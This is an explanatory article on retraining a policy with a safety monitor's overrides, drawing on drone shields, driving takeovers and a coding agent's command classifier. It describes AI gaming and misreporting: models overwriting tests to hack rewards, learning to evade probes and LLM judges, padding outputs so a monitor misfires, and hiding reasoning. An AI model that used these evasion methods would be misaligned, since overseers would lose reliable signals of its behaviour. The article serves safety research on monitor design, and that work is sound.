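# Should a Safety Monitor's Overrides Be Used to Retrain the Policy It Monitors?

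## What an override records, and what can be done with it

A safety monitor is a program, a model or a person that checks what an automated system is doing and judges whether it is safe. The system being monitored is called the policy, which in machine learning means the trained component that chooses a robot's actions or writes a language model's outputs. When the monitor judges something unsafe, it raises a flag. If it then blocks or replaces the action before it happens, the event is an override. Engineers have built safety monitors for drones, self-driving cars and, more recently, AI agents that run commands on a programmer's computer.

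Suppose a monitor has blocked several thousand actions over a few months, and the developer has the log. Each entry marks an action that the policy proposed and the monitor classified as unsafe, so the log looks like good training data. The developer could train the policy to copy whatever happened instead, or penalise it for what it proposed. If the policy then triggers fewer overrides, it may have become safer, or its unsafe actions may have become harder for the monitor to catch. The choice of training method depends first on what the entries contain, which varies a good deal between kinds of monitor.

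### Three logs

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article, uses a delivery drone as its running example. The drone's policy learns by reinforcement learning, without being shown the right route. The policy picks an action, and the environment returns a new situation and a number called the reward. Over many attempts, the training algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that bring more total reward. In the article's first demonstration, the drone earns reward for reaching its destination and loses some for every step and every collision.

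A drone that learns by trial will try some bad moves, so the developer adds a shield, a monitor that uses a model of the surroundings to calculate how likely each move is to end in a crash and replaces any move above a risk threshold with a safe one. Each log entry can record the drone's position, the proposed move, the calculated risk, the verdict and the correction, which is the move the drone made instead. The risk figure is worth keeping because the verdict depends on the threshold. A move with a 4% risk of collision is unsafe at a threshold of 3% but safe at 5%, and the article tests both thresholds.

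With a self-driving car, the monitor is often a person. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses takeovers from supervised cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Whenever a driver took the wheel, the car saved data from the 30 seconds before the takeover and the 30 seconds after it: the camera and laser-scanner readings, the model's plans, and how the person then drove. After the team removed faulty recordings, 11,162 segments remained, about four million frames. Each correction is a whole stretch of human driving, but the log has no equivalent of the shield's risk figure. Not every takeover is about danger. Navigation problems, such as failing to follow a right turn, made up 35.8% of the raw log, more than lane changes (33.5%) or obstacle avoidance (22.3%).

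The least detailed record comes from software. Claude Code is a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands for its user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, also a language model, that checks the riskier commands before they run and refuses those the user has not authorised. According to Anthropic's documentation, a refusal leaves a session identifier, the location of the transcript, the tool, the exact command and a reason, usually the name of a rule. In the documentation's example, the command deletes a build folder and the reason is "Irreversible Local Destruction".

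That record has no score and no correction. The agent receives the refusal and tries something else, but the same policy generates the second attempt, which may be no better than the first. Some entries contain no judgement, because Claude Code also refuses a command when the classifier is unavailable or returns an answer the software cannot parse. Anyone training on this log would have to remove those entries first.

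One notation covers all these cases. *A Survey on Intervention-based Learning* uses (*s*, *a*ₙ, *a*ₕ, *I*, *s*′) for the record that one method, Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO), stores at each step of a takeover. Here *s* is the situation, *a*ₙ the action the policy proposed, *a*ₕ the action the human took, *I* whether the human intervened, and *s*′ the next situation. A shield can fill in every entry if its replacement action is used as *a*ₕ, but the coding agent's log leaves *a*ₕ empty.

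### What the logs leave out

Override logs omit the unsafe actions that the monitor missed. A monitor's recall is the share of unsafe actions that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of safe actions that it flags. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had overstepped its instructions, a recall of 83%. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary commands from the company's employees.

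In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but mistaken something the user had said for consent. A request to clean up a pull request, for example, does not authorise overwriting the shared history. A log from this classifier will therefore underrepresent cases in which a vague instruction seems to cover a drastic step, and a policy trained on it will learn little about them.

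Human monitors can miss a much larger share of dangerous actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session where one approval prompt showed a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so the lack of an override is weaker evidence that an action was safe when it comes late in a human monitor's session.

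An override also doesn't record why the policy proposed the action. Anthropic lists four possibilities for a coding agent. It may have been overeager, pursuing the user's goal beyond what the user would approve. It may have made an honest mistake, such as assuming a shared resource was a test copy. Someone may have hijacked it with instructions planted in a file or web page. Or the model may be misaligned, pursuing a goal of its own. Any of these could lead an agent to try to delete the same branch, and blocking the deletion is right in every case. But the right training response depends on the cause. An agent that lacked a fact needs to be given it, while penalizing an agent with its own goal could teach it to hide that goal better.

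Finally, the log cannot show what would have happened without the override. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, had to simulate it for the 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove in 2019 with trained operators aboard. For each disengagement, meaning any moment when the self-driving mode switched off, they ran the car's software onward from the recorded sensor data and checked whether its path crossed anyone else's. If it did, they replaced the other road user's recorded movement with a model of how people brake or swerve. More than 99.9% of disengagements led to no simulated contact. Only a tiny fraction of disengagements had anything to do with safety, so most of those without contact were not false alarms. But a developer who treated every disengagement as a mistake by the policy would be training it on noise.

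California's regulators had the same trouble with counting. The state used to require companies testing self-driving cars to submit a yearly summary of disengagements. Its definition was narrower than Waymo's, covering only technical failures and safety-related takeovers. California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* required the type of road, who had initiated the event and a plain description of the cause. New rules in April 2026 replaced the summary with reports on hard braking, stranded vehicles and system failures, according to California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). In its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, the California DMV agreed with commenters who had warned that companies would over-report routine deactivations with no bearing on safety.

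### Six uses for the same record

Besides reinforcement learning, the developer can use imitation learning, which trains a policy to reproduce recorded actions and needs no reward.

| Option | What the developer does | What the record must hold | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the policy alone | Keeps the monitor running and does not train on the log | Nothing in particular | The policy goes on proposing unsafe actions, and some get past the monitor |
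| Imitate the correction | Trains the policy to produce the correction in that situation | The situation and a good correction | The policy copies late or needless corrections |
| Penalise | Subtracts reward when the monitor flags or overrides | The situation, the proposed action, and a verdict or score | Evasion: the policy draws fewer flags without giving up the unsafe behaviour |
| Screen out | Leaves flagged samples out of the training update, with no penalty | The proposed action and the verdict | Unsafe samples that the monitor missed stay in |
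| Repair the task or the monitor | Changes the instructions, permissions or reward behind the action, or fixes the monitor's error | Enough context for a person to find the cause | A monitor adjusted to block less may also miss more |
| Reserve for testing | Keeps the record out of training and tries later versions on it | A situation that the developer can replay, with a checked label | The test covers only what the monitor caught |

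An override can change what happens in a session without retraining the policy. When the classifier blocks a command, Claude Code passes the refusal to the agent with an instruction to look for a safer path. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, it hands control back to the user.

Several of these options can be combined. *TakeAD* (2025) uses one set of takeovers by an expert driving program twice, first to train the driving policy to imitate the expert and then to train it to prefer the expert's behaviour. HACO learns from the human's action and also penalises the policy for making the human step in. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) divides methods for this kind of further training of driving systems into those that use penalties from the environment, such as penalties for traffic infractions, and those that use an expert's demonstrations.

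Testing is harder to combine with the other uses, because a record that has shaped a system can no longer be used to test it independently. Waymo adds its disengagements to a library of scenarios for testing new software. Schwall and colleagues reported results only for the software running at the time, explaining that later versions had already benefited from the 2019 events. Anthropic drew its 52 test cases from actions that employees had denied or that someone had flagged afterwards. It also tuned the first stage of its classifier on those cases, so they are weaker evidence about the classifier.

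Anthropic's later repair of the monitor was tested more cleanly. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had got past the classifier. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by showing it more about the environment it protects, and Apollo then tested it on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. A repair can also make the classifier block less. Anthropic lets organisations specify which code repositories, storage and domains they trust, so that the classifier stops blocking routine internal work.

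### What training on overrides might teach

People who work with robots tend to expect a policy to learn from corrections. Physical Intelligence's *π\*0.6* (2025), which describes a robot model that makes coffee and folds laundry, compares the stages of training to being shown a skill, being coached in it and then practising it. The argument for coaching is that errors build up. A policy that has only copied demonstrations makes a small mistake, which puts it in a situation the demonstrations never covered, where it makes a larger one. A correction shows it how to recover from a mistake it actually makes. With corrections and practice together, the robot more than doubled its hourly output of espresso drinks, though that result does not show how much each contributed.

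The effect of imitation alone is easier to see in the driving data. Ren and colleagues tested their policies in simulated scenes rebuilt from takeovers held out of training. The original policy succeeded in 70.87% of the scenes, and direct imitation of the takeover recordings raised this to 75.30%, but it made the policy slightly worse in two of the five types of scene. Drivers sometimes step in late, or when the car's plan was fine, and a policy that copies them also learns the delay. When the team used a trained scoring model to replace some of the recorded driving with better candidates, including the driver's own manoeuvre begun up to 2.5 seconds earlier, the success rate rose to 81.60%.

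The opposite expectation is that penalties teach a policy to avoid detection, much as fines can teach motorists to slow down only near speed cameras. *Deep deceptiveness*, an essay on AI alignment, makes this argument about a future general AI whose developers train it against every sign of deception. The system's circumstances would still make deceiving them useful for its objectives, and a system that is good at exploiting useful facts can find a way to do so through steps that each look innocent. The essay relies on an invented story and has no measurements, but later experiments on language models' written reasoning have produced a simpler kind of evasion.

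Penalties do work when they attach to the harm itself. In the demonstration from *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a drone with no shield eventually learned to avoid collisions because each one cost it reward, and the only way to escape that cost was not to crash. A penalty for overrides attaches to the monitor's verdict, which leaves other ways out. If a share *u* of the policy's actions is unsafe, and the monitor has recall *R* and false-positive rate *F*, then the share of actions that it flags is

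*u* × *R* + (1 − *u*) × *F*.

Training against flags rewards any reduction in this sum, whichever part of it changes. Suppose 100 of 10,000 actions are unsafe and the monitor has the 83% recall and 0.4% false-positive rate of Anthropic's classifier. It raises about 123 flags. If training halves the number of unsafe actions, flags fall to about 81, and eight or nine unsafe actions go unflagged. If the policy instead still takes 100 unsafe actions, but in forms that cut the monitor's recall to 40%, flags fall to about 80, and 60 unsafe actions go unflagged.

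## Judging whether the monitor is good enough to train on

Penalizing the policy for flagged actions can make it safer or only make it harder to catch. The result depends on what the monitor misses and on how much reward an unsafe action would receive if it got through. The developer can estimate both before training on any overrides.

### Monitors that miss nothing

If *u* is again the unsafe share of actions, *p* the monitor's recall and *f* its false-positive rate, the monitor flags a share *up* + (1 − *u*)*f* of all actions. With perfect recall and no false alarms, that share equals *u*, so the policy can lower its override count only by proposing fewer unsafe actions.

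*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines such a monitor exactly. It starts with a set of failures that must never happen, such as collisions, and finds the largest set of situations from which the system can still avoid failure forever. A car heading towards a wall two metres away at 100 km/h is outside that set, even though it has not crashed yet. An action is safe if every situation it might lead to is in the set. A perfect safety filter (control engineers' name for a device like a shield) always outputs a safe action and leaves a proposed action unchanged if it is already safe.

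Oh and colleagues proved that a policy trained with such a filter never causes a failure, even early in training when its proposals are poor. A learning algorithm that converges in ordinary settings still converges with the filter in place. The best policy it can find, when run with the filter, earns as much reward as the best policy that respects the safety limits without it. In their tests on simulated robot tasks, the filtered policies had no violations during training and performed as well as or better than unfiltered ones by the end of training.

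The proof assumes that a perfect filter exists, that every training run starts inside the safe set, and that the environment's rules stay fixed. A real shield is complete only for the hazards in its model, so the delivery drone's shield will not stop it from hitting a cable that the model omits. The guarantee also covers the policy only when the filter is in place. A policy can keep proposing crashes that the filter prevents, and earlier studies that Oh and colleagues cite found policies that repeatedly triggered their filters. Penalising those overrides carries little risk of evasion, but the guarantee no longer applies if the filter is then removed.

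### The break-even condition

Most monitors have gaps, and then the developer has to compare what the policy earns by misbehaving with what it earns by trying honestly. Let *U* be the reward for an unsafe act that goes undetected, *S* the average reward for an honest attempt, and *c* the penalty for a flag. On average, the unsafe act earns *U* − *pc* and the honest attempt earns *S* − *fc*. Honesty pays when

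(*p* − *f*)*c* > *U* − *S*.

The left side is the extra penalty that the unsafe act attracts. The right side is the extra reward that the task gives it.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) provide numbers to put into it. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems. They told the model in the prompt that a function called run_tests() would check its answer. If the model's code defined a function with that name, that function replaced the real tests and could pass any answer. Replacing the tests is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the task.

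Passing the tests earned 3 points and code that compiled earned 0.5, so an undetected hack was worth *U* = 3.5. When hacking began to increase rapidly, the model was solving about 35% of problems honestly, which gives *S* = 0.35 × 3 + 0.5 = 1.55. The penalty for being flagged was 3 points. Wong and colleagues simulated a monitor that was right 90% of the time, so it caught 90% of hacks (*p* = 0.9) and wrongly flagged 10% of honest attempts (*f* = 0.1). A hack then earns 3.5 − 2.7 = 0.8 on average, and an honest attempt earns 1.55 − 0.3 = 1.25. If recall (*p*) fell below 0.75 and the other numbers stayed the same, hacking would earn more than honest attempts.

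Because the penalty here equals the reward for a correct answer, the condition simplifies to *p* − *f* being greater than the share of problems the model fails to solve. Harder tasks therefore require a better monitor. *p* − *f* must exceed 0.65 when the model solves 35% of problems, and 0.80 when it solves 20%, its starting level.

Wong and colleagues also measured real monitors on sample outputs before using them in training. They ran one of them, a probe, at three settings. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The other monitors were LLM judges, which are language models that read and score the output. The last column of the table shows the penalty at which hacking and honesty would earn the same, if *U* and *S* are as above.

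| Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate | *p* − *f* | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, flags rarely | 13% | 0.8% | 0.12 | 16.0 |
| Probe, standard setting | 51% | 9.6% | 0.41 | 4.7 |
| Probe, flags often | 88% | 39.7% | 0.48 | 4.0 |
| GLM 5.1 judge | 67% | 4.2% | 0.63 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3 235B judge | 67% | 3.5% | 0.64 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash judge | 84% | 11.1% | 0.73 | 2.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 judge | 87% | 4.7% | 0.82 | 2.4 |

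With a penalty of 3, only the last two pass. The probe that flags often has the highest recall of the seven, but it also flags 40% of honest attempts, which cancels much of the deterrent.

A larger penalty would nominally bring any of these monitors up to the threshold, but it would also make evasion more valuable. If a monitor catches a hack 90% of the time, the hack loses an average of 2.7 points with a penalty of 3 and 5.4 points with a penalty of 6. A policy that finds an undetectable version of the hack avoids that entire loss.

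The calculation so far assumes that a hack keeps its task reward even when the monitor flags it. An override is harsher because it stops the action. If a blocked action earns nothing, and the policy gets no credit for whatever replaces it, the unsafe act has an expected reward of (1 − *p*)*U* − *pc* and the honest attempt has (1 − *f*)*S* − *fc*. With the numbers from the coding task, the break-even recall falls from 75% to 37%. With no penalty, blocking alone gives the honest attempt the higher expected reward once recall is above about 60%.

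### Recall can fall during training

These calculations all treat recall as fixed, which is correct only if the monitor's mistakes are random. The simulated monitor's mistakes were random because Wong and colleagues created it by flipping a random tenth of the true labels, so every style of hack was equally likely to escape detection.

Now suppose that a different monitor always catches one kind of hack, which makes up 90% of hacks before training, and never catches a second kind, which makes up the rest. Its recall before training is also 90%. But the first kind earns 0.5 and the second earns the full 3.5, so training shifts the policy towards the second kind and recall falls towards zero. The condition should therefore use recall on the least detectable version of the act that the policy can find, which a test on today's outputs cannot measure.

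Random errors do little harm. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes training runs in which the program checking a model's code randomly accepted some wrong code and rejected some correct code. The model's best average test score was 0.892 when the rate of each error was 5%, and 0.869 when it was 30%. These figures come from one random seed, so small differences between settings mean little, but the loss is clearly modest.

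Real monitors did worse in training than expected from their test scores. The GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B judges have almost the same scores in the table, but Wong and colleagues found that policies trained against GLM 5.1 solved more problems than those trained against Qwen3 235B.

Recall can fall even when the policy behaves well throughout. In one run by Wong and colleagues, the probe, on its most sensitive setting, initially flagged about 60% of outputs. The policy never hacked, so every flag was a false alarm. Over 400 training steps, flags fell almost to zero because the policy's internal activations had shifted away from the pattern the probe detected. When the researchers tested the probe on stored hacks from other runs, its recall had dropped from 89% to 48%. With recall at 48% and hardly any false alarms, a hack would earn a reward of about 2.06, compared with 1.55 for an honest attempt.

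In that run, the probe flagged so many honest attempts at the start that hacking would have earned more reward from the first step, yet the policy never adopted it. The condition predicts which behaviour reward will favour once the policy has tried both, but not whether or when the policy will find the unsafe one.

In practice, there is something like a threshold for how good a monitor must be. The essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises an experiment in which the research organisation FAR.AI trained language models against lie detectors. The models learned to evade the detector and lied more than 85% of the time when its recall was below about 70%, but lied less than 25% of the time when its recall was above about 80%. These percentages depend on the experiment's rewards and penalties and would differ for another task.

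### Why the policy proposed the action

The right side of the condition, *U* − *S*, raises the separate question, for each override, of whether the task reward favoured the unsafe action. A drone that flies into a wall loses reward, so this is an error by the task's own standard. But a drone that cuts across a forbidden area gains reward by saving time, because each step carries a penalty. The two overrides might look the same in the log.

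An error earns less task reward than an honest attempt (*U* < *S*), so a mediocre monitor is good enough. If the difference is larger than the average penalty that false alarms impose on an honest attempt (*S* − *U* > *fc*), the error earns less overall even when the monitor never catches it. Penalising the override then mostly speeds up learning that the task reward would produce anyway.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out the borderline case mathematically in *Rate or Fate?*. In their model a noisy checker is the only source of reward, so nothing separately favours a wrong answer. The share of wrong answers shrinks whenever the checker is better than chance, which for a monitor means *p* > *f*. In that case, noise slows learning but doesn't change where it ends up. If the checker is worse than chance, wrong answers take over. Their experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model on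 Python problems followed the same pattern. A task reward that favours the unsafe act raises the threshold for *p* − *f* from zero to (*U* − *S*)/*c*, which is 0.65 in the coding example.

A developer with a simulator or a sandbox can estimate *U* − *S* directly by replaying logged situations, letting the blocked action run, and comparing its task reward with that of a safe alternative. For a coding agent, this would help separate honest mistakes from overeager behaviour that finishes the job sooner.

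*Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more mathematical version of the comparison, using two gradients. *g*ᵣ is the change to the policy's parameters that raises expected reward fastest, and *g*꜀ is the change that raises expected safety cost fastest. If their inner product ⟨*g*ᵣ, *g*꜀⟩ is positive, a small step along *g*ᵣ raises both expected reward and expected safety cost. The test covers only the next small step, so it will miss a high-reward hack that the policy has not yet tried. If the developer counts flags as the safety cost, the test will also miss whatever harm the monitor fails to flag.

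When the task reward favours the unsafe act, changing the task may work better than improving the monitor. Easier problems raise *S* because honest attempts succeed more often. In Wong and colleagues' runs without a monitor, the model started hacking in every run on hard problems but in only 60% of runs on easier ones.

### From reasoning to actions

*Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict* (Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) similarly classifies rewards for a language model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. A developer can reward the outcome and also reward or penalise the contents of the reasoning. The two rewards are aligned if they push the policy in the same direction, orthogonal if neither affects the other, and in conflict if the policy needs the penalised kind of reasoning to earn the outcome reward. For example, penalising any mention of a hack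 while the tests still reward the hack creates a conflict. A reward for writing in short sentences would probably be orthogonal.

*A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) summarises experiments that included a set of basic Python problems. According to the summary, conflicting rewards could suppress discussion of the unwanted behaviour while leaving the behaviour in place.

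The classification applies easily to actions. An override penalty conflicts with the task reward when *U* is greater than *S* and agrees with it when *U* is smaller. The outcome of a conflict carries over less easily because reasoning and action are separate outputs, so a policy can stop writing about a hack and still commit it. An override applies to the action itself, so the policy has to find another version of the hack that earns the same reward and gets past the monitor.

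How easily a policy can hide bad behavior from its monitor depends on the setting. A drone has few ways to disguise a collision from a working range sensor, but hacks in code are easier to disguise because the same behavior can be written in many ways. Wong and colleagues' model, which wrote no reasoning, learned to surround its hacks with explanations that an LLM judge accepted.

A monitor that penalizes an agent's reasoning may also be easier to satisfy honestly if it can see the agent's actions. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* reports an argument by Josh Levy about an OpenAI experiment in which the monitor read the agent's reasoning but could not see its tool calls or code edits. The agent could escape the penalty just by hiding its plan. Levy suggests, though the experiment did not test this, that if the monitor had seen everything, solving the problem properly might have been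 easier than disguising both the plan and the actions.

Penalising a policy's actions can also make its reasoning less revealing. Drori, Marks and colleagues (2026), in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, found that this can happen even when models are trained against monitors that see only the final output. They give two causes. A model that learns to make its outputs look safe may do the same in its reasoning. And because each word depends on the words before it, safe-looking reasoning makes a safe-looking output more likely, so training reinforces both. A developer who penalises overridden actions therefore cannot assume that the chain of thought is unaffected as a record of why the policy acted.

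### Measuring the unsafe tendency

Retraining should reduce the policy's unsafe tendency, meaning its disposition to act unsafely when nothing would catch it. This term describes behaviour and assumes nothing about the policy's motives. To measure the tendency, the developer fixes a set of situations, lets the policy act in a sandbox with overrides switched off, and uses something other than the monitor to judge every action, including those the monitor would have passed. The estimate is the share of actions judged unsafe. The developer can use hidden tests to judge code and simulated collisions to judge driving.

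The override rate is a poor substitute. If *q* is the share of actions flagged, rearranging the earlier formula gives

*u* = (*q* − *f*)/(*p* − *f*),

which works only if the developer knows *p* and *f* as they are after training. In the earlier example, where recall fell to 40% and 100 unsafe actions raised only about 80 flags, a developer who still assumed 83% recall would calculate about 48 unsafe actions. The rate also falls when the policy simply meets fewer dangerous situations, which is why the set has to stay fixed.

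Zhou and Tao found how wide the gap can be when they trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, on Python problems where the reward depended on one visible test. A program could pass that test by returning the expected answer without solving the problem. Hidden tests, which did not affect the reward, identified the programs that did this.

Zhou and Tao's monitor assumed that a cheating model settles on its answer early. It cut the reasoning short, had the model answer at once, and compared that answer with the model's final one. Training penalised attempts that settled earlier than others on the same problem. Zhou and Tao tried two versions, with three runs of each that differed only in their random seed. After training, the monitor's median score was zero in all six runs, but the share of outputs that cheated was 9%, 13% and 16% in three runs and 88%, 93% and 94% in the other three. Six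 runs are too few to establish how often each outcome occurs, but they show that a median score of zero can accompany either a low or a high rate of cheating.

In one of the high-cheating runs, all 128 sampled outputs opened with the same empty remark about reading the test cases carefully. This filler pushed the answer past the point where the monitor cut off the reasoning.

A third monitor, a probe, read almost zero from the first recorded step, even though the model cheated in 95% to 97% of its outputs. The cause was the position at which Zhou and Tao read the probe, not evasion. They had validated it on activations at the end of the program, but during training they read it after an added question about whether the model had answered truthfully, where it gave no usable signal.

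## Crediting the proposed action or the one carried out

When a monitor replaces an action, the replacement usually earns some reward, although the break-even calculation for overrides assumed that a blocked action earns nothing. The learning algorithm has to credit that reward to an action. If a car's policy proposes driving fast and the monitor makes it drive slowly, the reward for arriving safely can be credited to "fast", to "slow" or to both. An override during training therefore affects what the policy learns even if the developer adds no penalty and never opens the log.

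### Where the shield sits

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, discuss this choice using a 100-litre hot-water tank. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry, and the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. The policy has to learn which water levels save the most energy, while a shield keeps the tank within its limits.

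Alshiekh and colleagues compute the shield by solving a safety game in which one player sets the valve and the other, the environment, picks any flow within the known limits. As *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains, the calculation starts by marking the failures (here, an empty or overflowing tank) as dangerous and works backwards. It then marks any state where, for every action, some response by the environment leads to a marked state. When there are no more states to mark, the unmarked ones form the safe set, and the shield permits only actions that are certain to keep the system inside it.

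This means the tank's valve may not open when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because it would then have to stay open for three seconds. In that time, up to 6 litres could flow in while none flowed out, which would fill a tank that already held 94 litres.

The shield can come before the policy or after it. If it comes before, it gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from. The proposed action is then always the one carried out, so the crediting problem doesn't arise and there are no overrides to log. Some common learning algorithms have versions that accept such a list. This approach works well when there are only a few possible actions, but *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey and benchmark, notes that no efficient general method exists for continuous actions such as steering angles.

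A shield placed after the policy lets the policy choose any action and replaces that action if it is unsafe. This arrangement also works with a policy that has finished training, and the policy needs no information about the shield. To keep replacements close to what the policy would have done, Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the policy rank actions and the shield take the first safe one.

When this shield replaces an action, the learning algorithm credits the executed action with the reward it earned. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss two rules for the proposed action. One gives it a negative reward as punishment, and the other gives it the same reward as the executed action. Under the second rule, the best policy may well propose unsafe actions, because the shield always replaces them with safe ones. Punishment discourages unsafe proposals but does not guarantee that the final policy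 makes none. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that, under either rule, the shield has to stay on after training.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends assigning the reward to the action the shield chose. If the algorithm does only that, the proposed action gets no update.

### Fast and slow

A single decision shows how these rules differ. A policy can propose "fast" or "slow". Driving slowly earns a reward of 5. Driving fast would cause a crash, with a reward of −100, but the shield always replaces "fast" with "slow", so the crash never happens.

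The algorithm keeps a learned value for each action, which is its estimate of the reward that the action brings. After each attempt it moves the estimate part of the way towards the credited reward:

new value = old value + *α* × (credited reward − old value),

where *α* is a number between 0 and 1. If *α* is 0.5 and the value starts at 0, repeated credits of 5 take it to 2.5, then 3.75, then 4.375, and eventually very close to 5.

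The table shows where the values settle if both start at 0 and the policy tries each action many times. The last column assumes that the policy picks each action with a probability proportional to *e* raised to that action's value. This is a form of the Boltzmann rule, which Alshiekh and colleagues used for exploration in a simulated driving task.

| Credit when the shield replaces fast with slow | Value of fast | Value of slow | Highest-valued action | Chance of choosing fast once the shield is gone |
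|---|---|---|---|---|
| The proposed action gets 5 | 5 | 5 | Tie | 50% |
| Only the executed action gets 5 | 0 | 5 | Slow | 0.7% |
| The proposed action gets 5 − 1 | 4 | 5 | Slow | 27% |
| The proposed action gets −1 as a punishment | −1 | 5 | Slow | 0.2% |

If the proposed action gets the full reward, the policy doesn't learn to prefer slow, because both proposals lead to slow driving and a reward of 5 while the shield is on. This does no harm until the shield is removed. The policy may then crash on its first attempt, depending on how it breaks the tie between the two proposals.

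Crediting only the executed action seems much safer here because the value of fast started at 0 and never changed. Developers sometimes start all values high so that the algorithm will try every action. If both values start at 10, a policy that always picks the action with the highest value soon proposes fast every time. The shield replaces it with slow every time, so only the value of slow changes, falling to 5. Fast stays at 10, and without the shield the policy crashes. A neural network adds another complication because it does not store a separate value for each situation. Its estimate for fast on this road will draw on other roads where the shield allowed fast driving and it earned a high reward.

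Subtracting 1 leaves fast 1 point behind slow. That is enough for a policy that always picks the highest value, but the gap reflects only the size of the penalty, not the crash. The gap can also disappear if the shield drives better than the policy. Suppose the policy brakes clumsily and earns only 3 when it drives slowly by itself. Proposing fast and letting the shield brake earns 5 − 1 = 4, so the policy will learn to rely on the shield. To prevent this, the penalty has to be larger than 2, the difference between what the shield and the policy earn by driving slowly.

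A policy also depends on its shield when the shield supplies a list of safe actions. The policy never tries actions missing from the list, so it learns nothing about them, and its choices may change once the list includes every action.

Crediting only the executed action can also cause problems for on-policy algorithms, which learn from actions the current policy chose. If the policy would choose to drive slowly 1% of the time but the shield makes it do so every time, the records no longer represent the policy's choices. Off-policy algorithms can learn from actions the current policy didn't choose.

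*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends recording the executed action by itself only with off-policy algorithms. In its benchmarks, recording the executed action helped when the safety mechanism moved each action to the nearest safe one, but hurt when the mechanism substituted a different action. The paper suggests this is because the policy was less likely to have chosen the substitute itself. The record that performed best overall included a penalty for when the mechanism changed the action.

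### Learning as if no one will interrupt

When a task has several steps, an override also affects the value of the actions that led up to it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates this with a warehouse robot that can sort boxes inside for a reward of 0.6 or go outside and carry boxes in for a reward of 1. On half of its trips outside it rains, and a person shuts the robot down and brings it in, so it earns nothing. A trip outside is then worth only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside, which nobody intended. Orseau and Armstrong add that removing the interrupted episodes from the training data is likely to introduce its own bias.

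They call a learning algorithm safely interruptible if, in the long run, interruptions during training do not stop it from finding the policy that would be best if no one ever interrupted again. Whether an algorithm has this property depends on how it values the next step. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, both update the value *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the executed action *a* in situation *s*, but they move it towards different targets:

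Q-learning: *r* + *γ* × (highest value of any action in *s*′)

Sarsa: *r* + *γ* × (value of the action carried out next in *s*′)

Here *r* is the reward, *s*′ the next situation, and *γ* a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Q-learning values going outside by the best next action, which is carrying a box. If we ignore the discount, going outside is worth 1, so the robot goes out. Sarsa uses what actually happened next. Half the time that was a shutdown, so Sarsa values going outside at 0.5 and the robot stays inside. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. They fixed Sarsa by having its update use a next action drawn from the policy instead of the one the interruption imposed.

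The proof requires the robot to carry out every action in every situation again and again, so the probability of an interruption may approach certainty as training goes on but cannot start there. A shield that blocks fast driving every time breaks this condition, which is why the value of fast stayed at its starting point in the example. If the shield let through one proposal in a hundred, Q-learning would eventually learn the true value of −100, and the policy would avoid fast driving without help. But each proposal let through would end in a crash, so this is practical only in a simulator.

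Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the developer has designed a correct reward. If the task reward favours the unsafe act, as it does for a drone that saves time by crossing a forbidden area, safe interruptibility does not stop the policy from learning to prefer that act. Suppose fast driving breaks a rule but causes no crash, and earns 8. An algorithm that disregards interruptions will value fast driving at 8 and slow driving at 5. The policy will keep proposing to drive fast throughout training, and will do so once the shield is removed.

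The result also does not cover policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly instead of learning a table of values. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether these methods can be made safely interruptible as easily. Developers commonly use methods of this kind to train language models.

### Ignoring, avoiding or deceiving the supervisor

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends this analysis to other kinds of override and other algorithms. The usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process, consists of situations, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one situation to another. Langlois and Everitt add a function *P*(*a* | *π*, *s*), the probability that action *a* is carried out when the policy is *π* and the situation is *s*. They call the result a modified-action Markov decision process.

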